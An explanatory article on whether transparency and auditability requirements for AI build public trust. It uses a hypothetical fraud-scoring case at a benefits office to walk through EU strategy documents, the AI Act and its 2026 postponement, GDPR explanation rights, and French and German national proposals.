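# Transparency and auditability requirements for AI systems as a basis for public trust

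## What transparency, auditability and public trust mean

Transparency and auditability requirements oblige the organisations behind artificial intelligence (AI) systems to disclose information about those systems, keep records of how they work, and let someone check them. The European Union and many national governments have proposed such requirements, and some are now law. One reason officials give for them is public trust. They argue that people will accept AI if they, or someone acting on their behalf, can find out how it reaches its decisions, and will reject it if nobody can. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) makes a version of this argument, claiming that even a perfectly safe system meets either blind acceptance or blanket rejection if nobody with a stake in it understands it.

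That is a claim about how people behave, so evidence can count for or against it. But "transparency" and "trust" each cover several things, and we may learn little about one of those things from evidence about another.

### One applicant and four sets of questions

In a hypothetical case, a city benefits office buys a fraud-scoring system from a software company. The system learned from ten years of applications, including those that investigators had marked as fraudulent, and it scores each new applicant from 0 to 100. The office investigates everyone who scores above 75. One applicant, a cleaner with two part-time jobs, scores 81, so the office stops her payments and asks for a year of bank statements.

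She first needs to know that a computer scored her, because otherwise she can't ask about anything else. Then she needs to know which facts went into the score, whether they are right, how much the score counted, and how to get a mistake corrected. French administrative law already grants much of this. According to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), anyone facing a public decision that rests even partly on an algorithm can ask how far the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, what operations it performed, and how much weight each parameter had in their case.

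People in her position also ask about things outside the model. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, half about software that predicts a job-seeker's prospects and half about a health wristband for older people. Participants could ask anything before deciding whether the system should go ahead. They asked about errors and data, but also about who was responsible and what the system was for. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked.

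To decide how much weight to give a score of 81, the caseworker needs to know how many of every hundred people above the cut-off turn out to have cheated, and whether the score is less accurate for people with irregular pay. A regulator is more concerned with the pattern across thousands of files than with this one, and needs to know the error rates for different groups, where the training data came from, what tests the company ran before the sale, and what the office then did with the scores.

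Most residents of the city will never read any of that. They can use more basic information, such as that the office scores applicants, why it does so, and that somebody competent and independent checks the system and has the power to stop it. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, base their account of public trust on this difference. They argue that members of the public are subject to AI rather than users of it, and often don't notice when they encounter it.

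So the question "is the system transparent?" has no single answer. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) treats transparency as a relation, in which a system is transparent to people in a given role to the degree that its structure can settle the questions they legitimately need to ask. The paper applies this idea to a recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. The boundary between two organisations caused difficulty there, as it does at the benefits office. EU law calls the software company the provider, because it develops and supplies the system, and the office the deployer, because it uses the system. The provider is responsible for the model's weights, but the deployer is responsible for the cut-off of 75, which may reflect only how many investigators it employs. Even if the company published everything about its model,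 that would only partly answer the question "why did you investigate me?"

### Four properties that come apart

Transparency here means the availability of information about an AI system's existence, purpose, data, design, performance and decisions. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for an output in terms that a particular person can understand. Traceability means keeping records and logs from which people can later reconstruct a decision and how the system was made. Auditability means that the system and its records let someone examine it against a stated standard. Usage varies. For example, the expert group that advised the European Commission put explainability under transparency and auditability under accountability.

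Suppose the office publishes the model's code and all of its several hundred thousand learned numbers. That is a lot of transparency, but the applicant still can't learn why she scored 81, and possibly nobody can. Now suppose the office publishes nothing, but writes to tell her that three changes of address in two years and an uneven income raised her score. She has an explanation she can contest, but the system's error rate and training data remain secret.

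A decision can be traceable and still be wrong. A log might show that the software read the applicant's file at 9:14, counted one change of address twice because of a clerical error, and sent investigators a score of 81. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, such as a log of what it did with which inputs, and records *about* a system, such as risk assessments and test criteria. A full reconstruction needs both, because traceability as *Outlining Traceability* (2021) describes it covers how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) argues that records establish how things relate to one another, but someone still has to judge whether the outcome was justified.

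*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that a system can be audited without being published or explained, though both help an auditor. The office could publish none of its code and still give the regulator its logs, a secure room and permission to run ten thousand test files through the model. If honest part-time workers scored above 75 twice as often as honest full-time workers, the regulator would have found a serious fault without being able to explain any single score. Conversely, if the office published its code but deleted each applicant's data after scoring, nobody could audit last year's decisions.

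An audit is a systematic check of a system against a stated claim, rule or standard. The maker's own staff carry out an internal audit, and outsiders carry out an external one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as the company's claim that nine in ten people scoring above 75 have committed fraud. Evaluation measures what a system or organisation does. How much an auditor can establish depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs; with white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) calls black-box access a minimum. Diakopoulos also cautions, as policy documents tend not to, that an audit produces information which someone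 else must then understand and use.

### Why people cannot see in

A decision is opaque when people cannot find out how it was reached. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*. The distinction is useful because each source calls for a different remedy.

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. The software company guards its model as a trade secret, and the office fears that fraudsters would learn to dodge a published formula. A duty to disclose can end this secrecy, or a regulator can get around it with confidential access. The second source is lack of expertise. Most people, including the applicant and probably her caseworker, can't understand the code and statistics, and disclosure alone doesn't change that. They need teaching, plainer language, or an expert who reads on their behalf. Burrell's remaining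 source is the complexity of the model. A system that learns from data may combine hundreds of variables in ways that don't match human reasoning, so even its own engineers, who can read the code, can't explain in ordinary terms why the score is 81 and not 60. Possible remedies are simpler models or techniques that approximate the reasons after the fact.

Plain language has its limits too. In the Vienna interviews reported by Schmude and colleagues, a researcher answered people's questions in person during two 15-minute periods. Most participants then rated their understanding the same as before, a few rated it higher and six rated it lower, though nine felt more confident in their decision. With 24 people and self-ratings, this can't settle much, and a lower rating may mean that someone had learned how much they had missed. But the results suggest that confidence and understanding are separate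 effects of an explanation.

Two complications don't fit neatly under Burrell's headings. First, sometimes the answer isn't in the system at all, and Brännström and colleagues argue that an explanation technique can then give at best an approximation and at worst something misleading. Second, systems change, so what the caseworker learned about the score in January may no longer hold if the company releases a new version in March. *Update Opacity* (2026) takes its title from this problem.

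### Trust, reliance and what deserves them

Most researchers start from a definition of trust from management studies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not it can be monitored or controlled. Applied to a system or institution, trust is a person's willingness to depend on it without being able to check it fully.

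This makes trust different from both cooperation and reliance. The applicant hands over her bank statements because she needs the money, which Mayer and colleagues would call cooperation, and cooperation doesn't require trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how operators deal with machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and other factors such as workload affect whether trust leads to reliance. A caseworker who opens an investigation on every high score because her manager counts the ones she skips is relying on a system she may not trust.

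Trustworthiness means the qualities that make a system or institution deserve trust, whether or not anybody trusts it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that writers use the word both for an objective attribute of a system and for people's perception of it. The international technical specification quoted in *Update Opacity* defines AI trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and European policy counts transparency as part of trustworthiness. Under such definitions, a more open fraud score automatically counts as more trustworthy, even if it accuses no fewer honest people.

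Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets out a stricter reading, in which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers test for this by making a system better or worse and observing whether people rely on it more or less as a result.

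Calibrating public trust can mean lowering it, even when a government hopes to raise it. If the benefits office honestly reports that twenty of every hundred people it investigates have committed fraud, residents who had assumed the figure was ninety should trust it less. A researcher who cares about calibration would count that as a success, but a minister who had promised that openness would build confidence in AI probably would not.

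Many studies measure perceived trustworthiness using Mayer and colleagues' three-part model. Ability is skill within a particular domain, such as catching fraud without flagging honest people. Benevolence is the belief that the other party means well towards you, apart from any profit motive, for example that the office wants her to receive what the law owes her rather than to save money. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person judging finds acceptable, such as hearing both sides before stopping a payment. The three can vary separately, and a lack of any one may undermine trust. Since software has no intentions, Lee and See translate the parts into performance (what the automation does), purpose (why its designers built it) and process (how it operates).

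It is doubtful how well this applies to the public, because the original model describes one person's trust in another at work. Knowles and Richards object that ordinary citizens can't assess the ability of every system that affects them, often can't tell when one has, and never get to choose. The applicant didn't evaluate the fraud score and decide to accept the risk of relying on it. Questionnaires may also mismeasure trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) mentions AI-specific trust scales that include transparency as a dimension of trust. On such a scale, disclosure could raise the "trust" score simply because respondents notice it, without making them more willing to depend on the system.

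### Whom the trust is for

A resident who says "I don't trust it" may mean the scoring system, the company that sold it, the office that runs it, or the regulator that allowed it. Trust in each can differ, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey study, therefore measures trust in the technology separately from trust in AI companies and in government as a regulator.

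Trust in institutions and trust in AI affect one another, but the direction of the effect is not obvious. The usual assumption is that people who trust their institutions will also trust the AI those institutions use or oversee, and that distrust carries over in the same way. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes a second possibility, that people may welcome AI because they regard existing institutions as corrupt or biased and imagine AI to be less so. For example, an applicant who thinks caseworkers play favourites might prefer to be scored by an AI system.

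Knowles and Richards consider the regulator's role the most important. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. On Knowles and Richards's account, public trust in AI would work in much the same way, through visible rules and sanctions and through documents that outsiders can audit. If that's right, a leaflet explaining a score to an applicant addresses a different kind of trust from the one most governments say they want.

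### From rule to trust, and from opacity to distrust

The claim that transparency requirements build public trust is really a chain of claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Link | At the benefits office | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| A government adopts a rule | The law makes the office tell applicants about the score and keep logs for a regulator | Texts of strategies and laws |
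| Organisations comply | The office sends the notices, and the company hands over its documents | Observation of rules in force |
| The information is sound | The reasons in the letter match what the model did, and an audit would catch a biased score | Technical tests of explanation and audit methods |
| It reaches people, or someone they rely on | The applicant understands the letter, or a regulator, journalist or advice worker reads the records for her | Observation of who uses disclosures, surveys of awareness, studies of comprehension |
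| Trust changes | She and other residents become more, or less, willing to depend on the office and its system | Controlled experiments, surveys, and theory about why trust should change at all |

A chain like this can fail even when each link seems fairly solid. If each of the four links after adoption had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are made up, but they show why evidence for one link only weakly supports the whole claim. An experimenter who gives volunteers a clear explanation has already ensured compliance and delivery, so the experiment tests only the change in trust. A survey respondent who says that openness *would* raise their trust is predicting their own reaction.

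An audit requirement could also make the system more trustworthy without changing how much the public trusts it. If the company expects an audit, it might fix its model before the sale. Fewer honest people would then face investigation, even if no one in the city had heard of the rule.

The converse chain starts from opacity. People can't find out how the office reached its decision, and something goes wrong, or they suspect that it has. When they learn that nobody can or will account for it, they blame the secrecy as well as the mistake. Their distrust then spreads from this one score to the office, or to AI in general. This chain can also break, because opacity may hide the failure and keep trust undeservedly high until the failure is discovered. Real cases of opaque systems that failed are the natural evidence, but the harm and the secrecy occur together, so it is hard to tell which reduced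 trust. Experiments can separate the two by varying openness while holding the error fixed, and repeated surveys can show whether distrust spreads beyond the system that failed. Neither chain implies the other, since opacity might destroy trust in a scandal even if openness does little to create it in ordinary times.

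## What European Union strategies and law propose

Adoption is the easiest link in this chain to check because the European Union publishes its reasons with its rules. It had a research strategy for AI in 2018 and a law, the AI Act, by 2024. In July 2026 it postponed the part of the Act that matters most to someone in the benefits applicant's position. Officials asked for openness at every stage, but not always for the same reason. Sometimes they expected it to make people trust AI. At other times they argued that authorities can't enforce the law against systems they can't inspect, which would be true even if the public never noticed the openness.

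### How trust became a reason to legislate

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* in April 2018. It proposed funding research into explainable AI after 2020. The Commission said in a footnote that people should be able to understand the basis of a system's actions, which would increase transparency and reduce the risk of bias or error. These benefits do not depend on whether the public trusts AI. In a passage on acceptance, the Commission focused on jobs, writing that giving workers a chance to adapt "will be crucial for people to accept AI".

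Trust is more prominent in the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2018). Much of the plan concerns money, including a target of at least 20 billion euros of public and private investment over three years, but it also commits the EU to "trusted AI" and to world leadership in it. By April 2019 the Commission was calling trust "a prerequisite" for a human-centric approach. Trust was also partly a selling point, as the Commission hoped in the same document to give European AI companies a competitive advantage.

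The European Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group from universities, companies and civil society what trustworthy AI would require. After more than 500 comments on a draft, the group's answer became the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, the campaign group and members of a Swiss research task force rejected the guidelines' central term.

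Transparency is one of the seven requirements in the Guidelines, and it has three parts:

- Traceability means documenting the data, the labelling and the algorithms behind a decision. The software company would record where its ten years of applications came from and how investigators decided which ones were fraudulent.
- Explainability covers the model's workings and also the human decisions around it, so the benefits office would have to explain why it scores applicants at all.
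- Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what it can and can't do.

The group placed auditability under accountability, a separate requirement from transparency. Auditors should be able to assess the algorithm, the data and the design process, but the company does not have to publish its intellectual property. The group also wanted independent auditors to be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights.

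The group also recognised that its requirements might be impossible to meet in full, because it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such "black box" systems, it proposed that traceability, auditability and honest communication about the system's capabilities could take the place of an explanation, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be.

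This compromise is sensible, but it changes who receives the information. An explanation goes to the applicant, who can use it to contest her score of 81. Logs and audit files go to a specialist, and she can only hope that the specialist examines them. The group also held that people should be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever a system significantly affects their lives, as a stopped benefit surely does. If the fraud model is a black box, the Guidelines give grounds both for switching to a simpler model and for accepting the fallback, without settling which the office should do.

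The Guidelines aren't binding, and the checklist that the group finalised in July 2020 is a voluntary self-assessment for developers and deployers.

### The evidence in the White Paper

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) made the case for binding rules. The Commission wrote that lack of trust, along with a lack of investment and skills, is "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". It argued that a clear regulatory framework would build trust among consumers and businesses and so speed up adoption.

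The Commission cites no evidence for its claim that distrust holds back the use of AI. The sentence has no footnote, and the surrounding passage mentions no survey, experiment or product that failed because people distrusted it. The Commission does cite sources for other claims. It supports the claim that AI can be biased with one study of facial analysis programs and another of risk assessment in Catalonia's juvenile justice system, and it takes its investment figures from a consultancy. The closest it comes to evidence about trust is the trial of the expert group's checklist, in which more than 350 organisations took part. They reported that existing law in many sectors didn't specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. Their feedback is evidence of a gap in the law, but it doesn't show that the gap discourages people from using AI.

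The claim could still be true, but uptake doesn't always depend on trust. According to the White Paper, rules would give citizens the confidence to take up AI and companies the legal certainty to innovate with it. A company that holds back because it can't tell who would be liable for an accident doesn't distrust AI in the usual sense. It wants clear rules, and almost any might do. The benefits applicant doesn't choose whether AI is used, so her distrust won't necessarily slow adoption.

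The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) cites, in a footnote, an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add 294.9 billion euros to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The estimate compares a common framework with separate action by each member state, so it is relevant to the value of having the same rules across the EU but provides little evidence on whether openness makes people trust AI.

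The White Paper's other argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the public knows or feels. Opacity makes it hard for authorities and affected people to verify how a decision was made, and therefore whether it was lawful. The European Commission proposed that companies keep records of their training data, programming and testing, so that someone could trace how a questionable decision came about. It added that record-keeping might also lead companies to think about the rules earlier.

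The Commission also wanted high-risk systems to be checked before sale, possibly including their algorithms and training data. Testing centres would make independent audits possible, and the Commission claimed, again without a citation, that independent assessment "will increase trust". It conceded that a check before sale generally isn't a good way to verify duties to inform people, so the duties that the public would notice are the hardest to certify. An assessor can test a model's accuracy in advance, but can't know whether an office will send a comprehensible letter two years later.

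### What the AI Act reveals, and to whom

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies most of its transparency duties to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow or preparatory task, but never systems that profile individuals. A fraud score is a profile, so the software company and the office would probably both have duties, even if the company's product only picks out files for investigation. They would owe those duties to different readers.

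The office learns most directly from the company. Article 13 requires the company to design the system so that the office can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it becomes risky and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover performance for particular groups. A caseworker might learn from them that the score is less reliable for people with irregular pay, but she might not learn how many people who score above 75 have actually cheated, since the office chose that cut-off and the company may never have tested it.

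The AI Act gives regulators access to detailed technical documentation. Article 11 requires the company supplying a high-risk system to prepare this documentation before the system goes on sale. It must cover the main design choices, what the model optimises for, where the training data came from, how it was labelled and how the system performed in tests. The company must keep the documentation for ten years. Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically, and both the company and the office using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is a short time for someone who first learns of her score when a dispute reaches court. The Act also leaves the content of the logs fairly open, listing specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. A fraud detection system's logs must help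 people identify risks and monitor its operation, but they may not contain enough information to reconstruct why it gave someone a particular score.

The company itself usually checks that all this is in order before the sale. Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider establishes that a system meets the Act's requirements. For the fraud score, the company checks its own quality management, reviews its own documentation, confirms that the development process matched it and then signs a declaration. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms that among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body. A provider of a biometric system can still choose to do without one if it fully applies the official technical standards. AI in regulated products such as medical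 devices follows the procedures that already exist for those products, some of which involve outside assessors.

For most listed uses, the Act leads to an internal audit rather than assessment by the White Paper's testing centres. According to the Act's preamble, this limit on outside certification is suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and these systems pose a different kind of risk. The reason is fair, since a certifier who had never examined a benefits model would add little to the assessment. However, the Commission had tied its claim about trust to an independent audit.

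As a public body, the office must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, under Article 27. The assessment describes who will be affected, which harms are likely, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, and the office sends the results to the regulator. Under Article 26, the office must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. If a decision based on the score has a serious adverse effect on an applicant, Article 86 gives her a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation would include that a score above 75 triggered the investigation. It is less clear whether it would include the three changes of address that raised the score, because the article refers to the elements of the decision and not to the workings of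 the model.

Everyone else can consult a public database, where Article 49 requires the company to register the system and the office to register its use of it. The entry includes the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the instructions for use and a summary of the office's impact assessment. A local journalist could learn a good deal from the entry, but it doesn't include the model's weights or training data. Entries about policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

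Two other well-known provisions have little bearing on this case. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-detectable form. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose them as such. The applicant never interacts with the fraud score, so Article 50 does not help her unless the office also runs a chatbot. Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. If the software company used such a model to read bank statements, it would receive some of that documentation, but the applicant would see only the public summary.

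### The older right in data protection law

The applicant may have a stronger right under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "meaningful information" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

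The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her personal data.

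Under the Court's ruling, the office also couldn't comply by sending the applicant a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because she could understand neither. The Court suggested that an organisation might instead tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the outcome. For example, the office might write that the applicant would have scored 68, below the cut-off, if she had changed address once instead of three times. She could check that against her own records and object if a clerk had counted a move twice.

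The agency had relied on trade secrets, and Austrian law as a rule denied access where disclosure would endanger them. The Court rejected such a blanket rule. An organisation that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The applicant may therefore not see the protected material, but an authority or court will have examined it, which is close to the expert group's fallback.

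The Court described the purpose of the right as letting people express their point of view and contest the decision, which does not include building public trust in AI.

The right clearly applies to decisions made solely by automated means. That condition seems to be met if the benefits office stops payments whenever a score passes 75 and nobody reviews the file. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court had already held that a score can itself count as the automated decision if the party receiving it draws strongly on it. If a caseworker really weighs the file, the office can argue that the GDPR right doesn't apply. Member states may also restrict the right by law for important public purposes, which under the GDPR include social security.

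Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap left by the GDPR, because it covers more decisions, including those in which a human takes part. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it may require an explanation only of the part the score played in the decision. For the narrower set of decisions the GDPR covers, the Court interprets it as giving people a right to an explanation of the logic that produced the score.

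### The postponement of 2026

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them.

| What the rules cover | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
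| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Other duties in Article 50, and marking for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that predate the high-risk rules | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The last grace period for marking has just ended, and all of Article 50 now applies. The Slovenian communications regulator AKOS points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra months for marking never applied to the other transparency duties, such as disclosing deepfakes. People now have a right to know when they are chatting with a company's AI assistant, but those whose benefits depend on a fraud score have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

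The right to explanation in Article 86 probably gives her nothing yet. It has formally applied since August, because the amendment postpones only three sections of the Act and Article 86 is in none of them. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those don't apply until December 2027. If the office already uses its system by then and the company doesn't significantly redesign it, both have until August 2030 to comply.

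The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of many national supervisory structures. The Act sets out requirements in general terms and leaves the details to those standards. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply without knowing what counted as compliance, at a higher cost than lawmakers had expected, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same requirements differently. Audits especially need the details, because an auditor can't judge whether a fraud score that is right seven times in ten meets an "appropriate level of accuracy" without a more specific standard. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) adds that the underlying obligations haven't changed and that companies need considerable time to build the documentation and risk management to meet them.

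One argument against the delay is that offices and employers already use AI to score people without waiting for standards, so applicants go another 16 months without the rules' protection. The delay also extends an exemption to high-risk systems launched during those months. The rules cover a system that was on the market before they applied only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union explains that this exemption applies to a whole type and model, not just the units already sold. A company could sell one copy of a recruitment program to a private employer in November 2027 and go on selling the unchanged design for years without these duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance.

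Some of the postponed duties never needed a technical standard. One is the duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, which can take a single sentence in a letter, such as "A computer program scored your application." In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that standards were missing but asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for certain obligations, including transparency. Lawmakers kept it for Article 50 but postponed the notice about high-risk systems. The lack of standards seems a convincing reason to delay conformity assessments but a rather weak one to delay that notice.

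Under the amendment, a provider that works in a listed area but considers its own system harmless must still register it, though it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. The European Union describes this as a more proportionate registration duty, and regulators can still ask for the full assessment. But a provider that wrongly exempts its system avoids nearly every other duty for it, and the public now has less information to help identify such errors.

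### Who controls the explanation

Legal critics of the Act make a similar but broader complaint. They argue that it gives people explanations instead of openness, and that these explanations come from the companies with the most to lose from being frank.

Much of this proves true when one traces the information that reaches the applicant. The office's letter about her score would draw on instructions written by the company, which also wrote the system's database entry and carried out the conformity assessment. She can't check any of these against the model, because the Act gives her, journalists and academics no right of access to the model or its training data. If the company's description left out that the score works badly for people with two jobs, she couldn't learn this from any of the documents available to her.

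The Act relies on regulators rather than the applicant to check the system. Under Article 74, they get full access to the documentation and to the company's training and testing data, remotely if necessary. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess the system and other tests and audits have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain the documentation too, although since the amendment they have to request it through the market regulator. The applicant can also complain to that regulator. Regulators therefore have confidential white-box access, which addresses the worry about trade secrets because nothing has to be published.

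The amendment to the AI Act strengthened oversight of some systems. It gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office is also responsible for AI in the largest online platforms, where the audits required by the Digital Services Act come first. It can enter business premises, order a company to explain its system, appoint independent auditors and fine companies that supply misleading information. It must publish its decisions on infringements and binding commitments, and name the companies.

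So the critics are wrong if they mean that nobody outside the company can test its account, but they are right about what the public receives. The reply to them depends heavily on regulators acting, because a right of access doesn't help detect a biased score until someone with the skill and time uses it. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the national authorities weren't ready. One of those authorities would oversee the fraud score, since the company didn't build it on a general-purpose model of its own, and the AI Office's duty to publish doesn't bind national authorities.

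On Knowles and Richards's account, public trust would also require residents to see that somebody with authority checks the score. But in the database they would find a declaration, signed by the company that sells the system, that it meets the law's requirements.

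## What national AI strategies propose

National governments had different ideas about who should check AI systems, often before the European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. France considered having state experts test algorithms for courts, Germany's advisers wanted to give supervisors a live connection to the riskiest systems, and Malta offered companies a certificate. Few of these plans became law as intended, but they show how governments expected transparency to affect trust and how far they were willing to require it.

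### What governments had promised by 2021

*National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Van Roy, Rossetti and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reviews European countries' AI plans. By June 2021, 20 EU member states and Norway had published a strategy, and the other seven member states were finishing theirs.

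Many governments had set up ethics committees, which issue recommendations, monitor how people develop and use AI, and spread good practice through training and codes of conduct. Several were awarding or preparing certificates for AI that companies had developed ethically and transparently. Most were also changing their laws, often one sector at a time. For example, Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany, Lithuania and Spain had adopted rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads. Finland and Portugal were drafting rules on automated decisions, which are more relevant to a benefits office.

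Little of this would have helped the applicant who scored 81. An ethics committee can recommend that the office be open about its fraud score, but that doesn't oblige anyone to hand over the logs. The review is also a better guide to what governments intended than to what they achieved, because government representatives validated the entries for their own countries and many of the measures were still announcements. Several strategies included plans for regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under relaxed rules, but Van Roy and colleagues found that these had barely begun in most countries.

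Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés (2022), in *Investing in AI for social good*, searched 15 European strategies for concrete investments, which they treated as a sign of commitment. They found funds for education and similar purposes, but thought that governments underestimated other measures, such as dialogue with the people affected. Planned investment is an imperfect sign of commitment, since a duty to notify applicants costs a government almost nothing and could still matter a lot to them.

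### French experts who could test an algorithm

France came closest to proposing an inspectorate. An inquiry led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, published a report in March 2018 that became a basis for the French strategy. The report proposed a body of experts who could audit algorithms and databases by any means they considered necessary. Regulators and the Defender of Rights, an official who handles discrimination complaints, would be able to call on these experts during an investigation.

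The experts would mainly have supplied evidence. Someone who suspects that an algorithm discriminates can observe its results from outside, but courts often won't accept those observations as proof. An official audit would carry more weight and wouldn't always involve reading source code. To check a recruitment website, the experts might submit a very large number of CVs from men and women with the same career paths, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. The state could force the company to open an interface for such tests. The experts could test the fraud score for bias against part-time workers in the same way.

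This plan had an advantage over the AI Act's approach, which had to wait for technical standards. France already prohibited discrimination in areas such as employment and housing, so the experts would have had existing law to test against. But the law covered only the grounds it listed. Holding two part-time jobs probably isn't one of them, so the cleaner would have a case only if the pattern also disadvantaged a protected group, such as women.

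Mission Villani admitted that almost nobody yet had the skills to audit AI systems, and it did not want to leave the audits to the state. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had five full-time specialists in this kind of work, and the mission doubted that any French newsroom or association could match it. It concluded that the authorities would have to give outside auditors funding and access to data.

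The inquiry gave two reasons for this. One was that biased systems could cause "widespread distrust of AI", which might curb its development and benefits. The other was that society shouldn't allow certain important decisions, such as those about credit or housing, to be made without an explanation. The second reason would apply even if everybody already trusted the systems.

The proposals weren't binding, and France has not built the inspectorate that Villani described. In 2020 the government created PEReN, a team of data scientists and engineers who assist regulators that have their own investigative powers. In 2025 it added an institute to coordinate the state bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Both supply some of the missing skills, but neither provides an expert whom benefits applicants can consult about their scores.

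### Germany's five levels of risk

In its November 2018 strategy, the German Federal Government wrote that people will trust algorithms in decision-making only "if the use of AI is made transparent". It was less firm about what to do, promising to examine whether state agencies or private auditors should verify such decisions. Companies might have to show these auditors every element of the process, though without giving up commercial secrets, and auditing standards would first have to be developed.

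Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), a government advisory body of 16 members, most of them scholars and data protection officers, proposed that the requirements on a system should increase with the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. The examples in the table come from AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind*.

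| Level | Potential for harm | Example | What the commission proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Drinks dispenser | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Online prices that change with demand | Notice that an algorithm is in use, a published risk assessment, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Prices tailored to each customer | In addition, possibly a licence before use |
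| 4 | Serious | Credit scoring by a near-monopoly | In addition, possibly publication of the factors, their weights, the data and the model, and a live connection for supervisors |
| 5 | Untenable | Autonomous weapons | Complete or partial ban |

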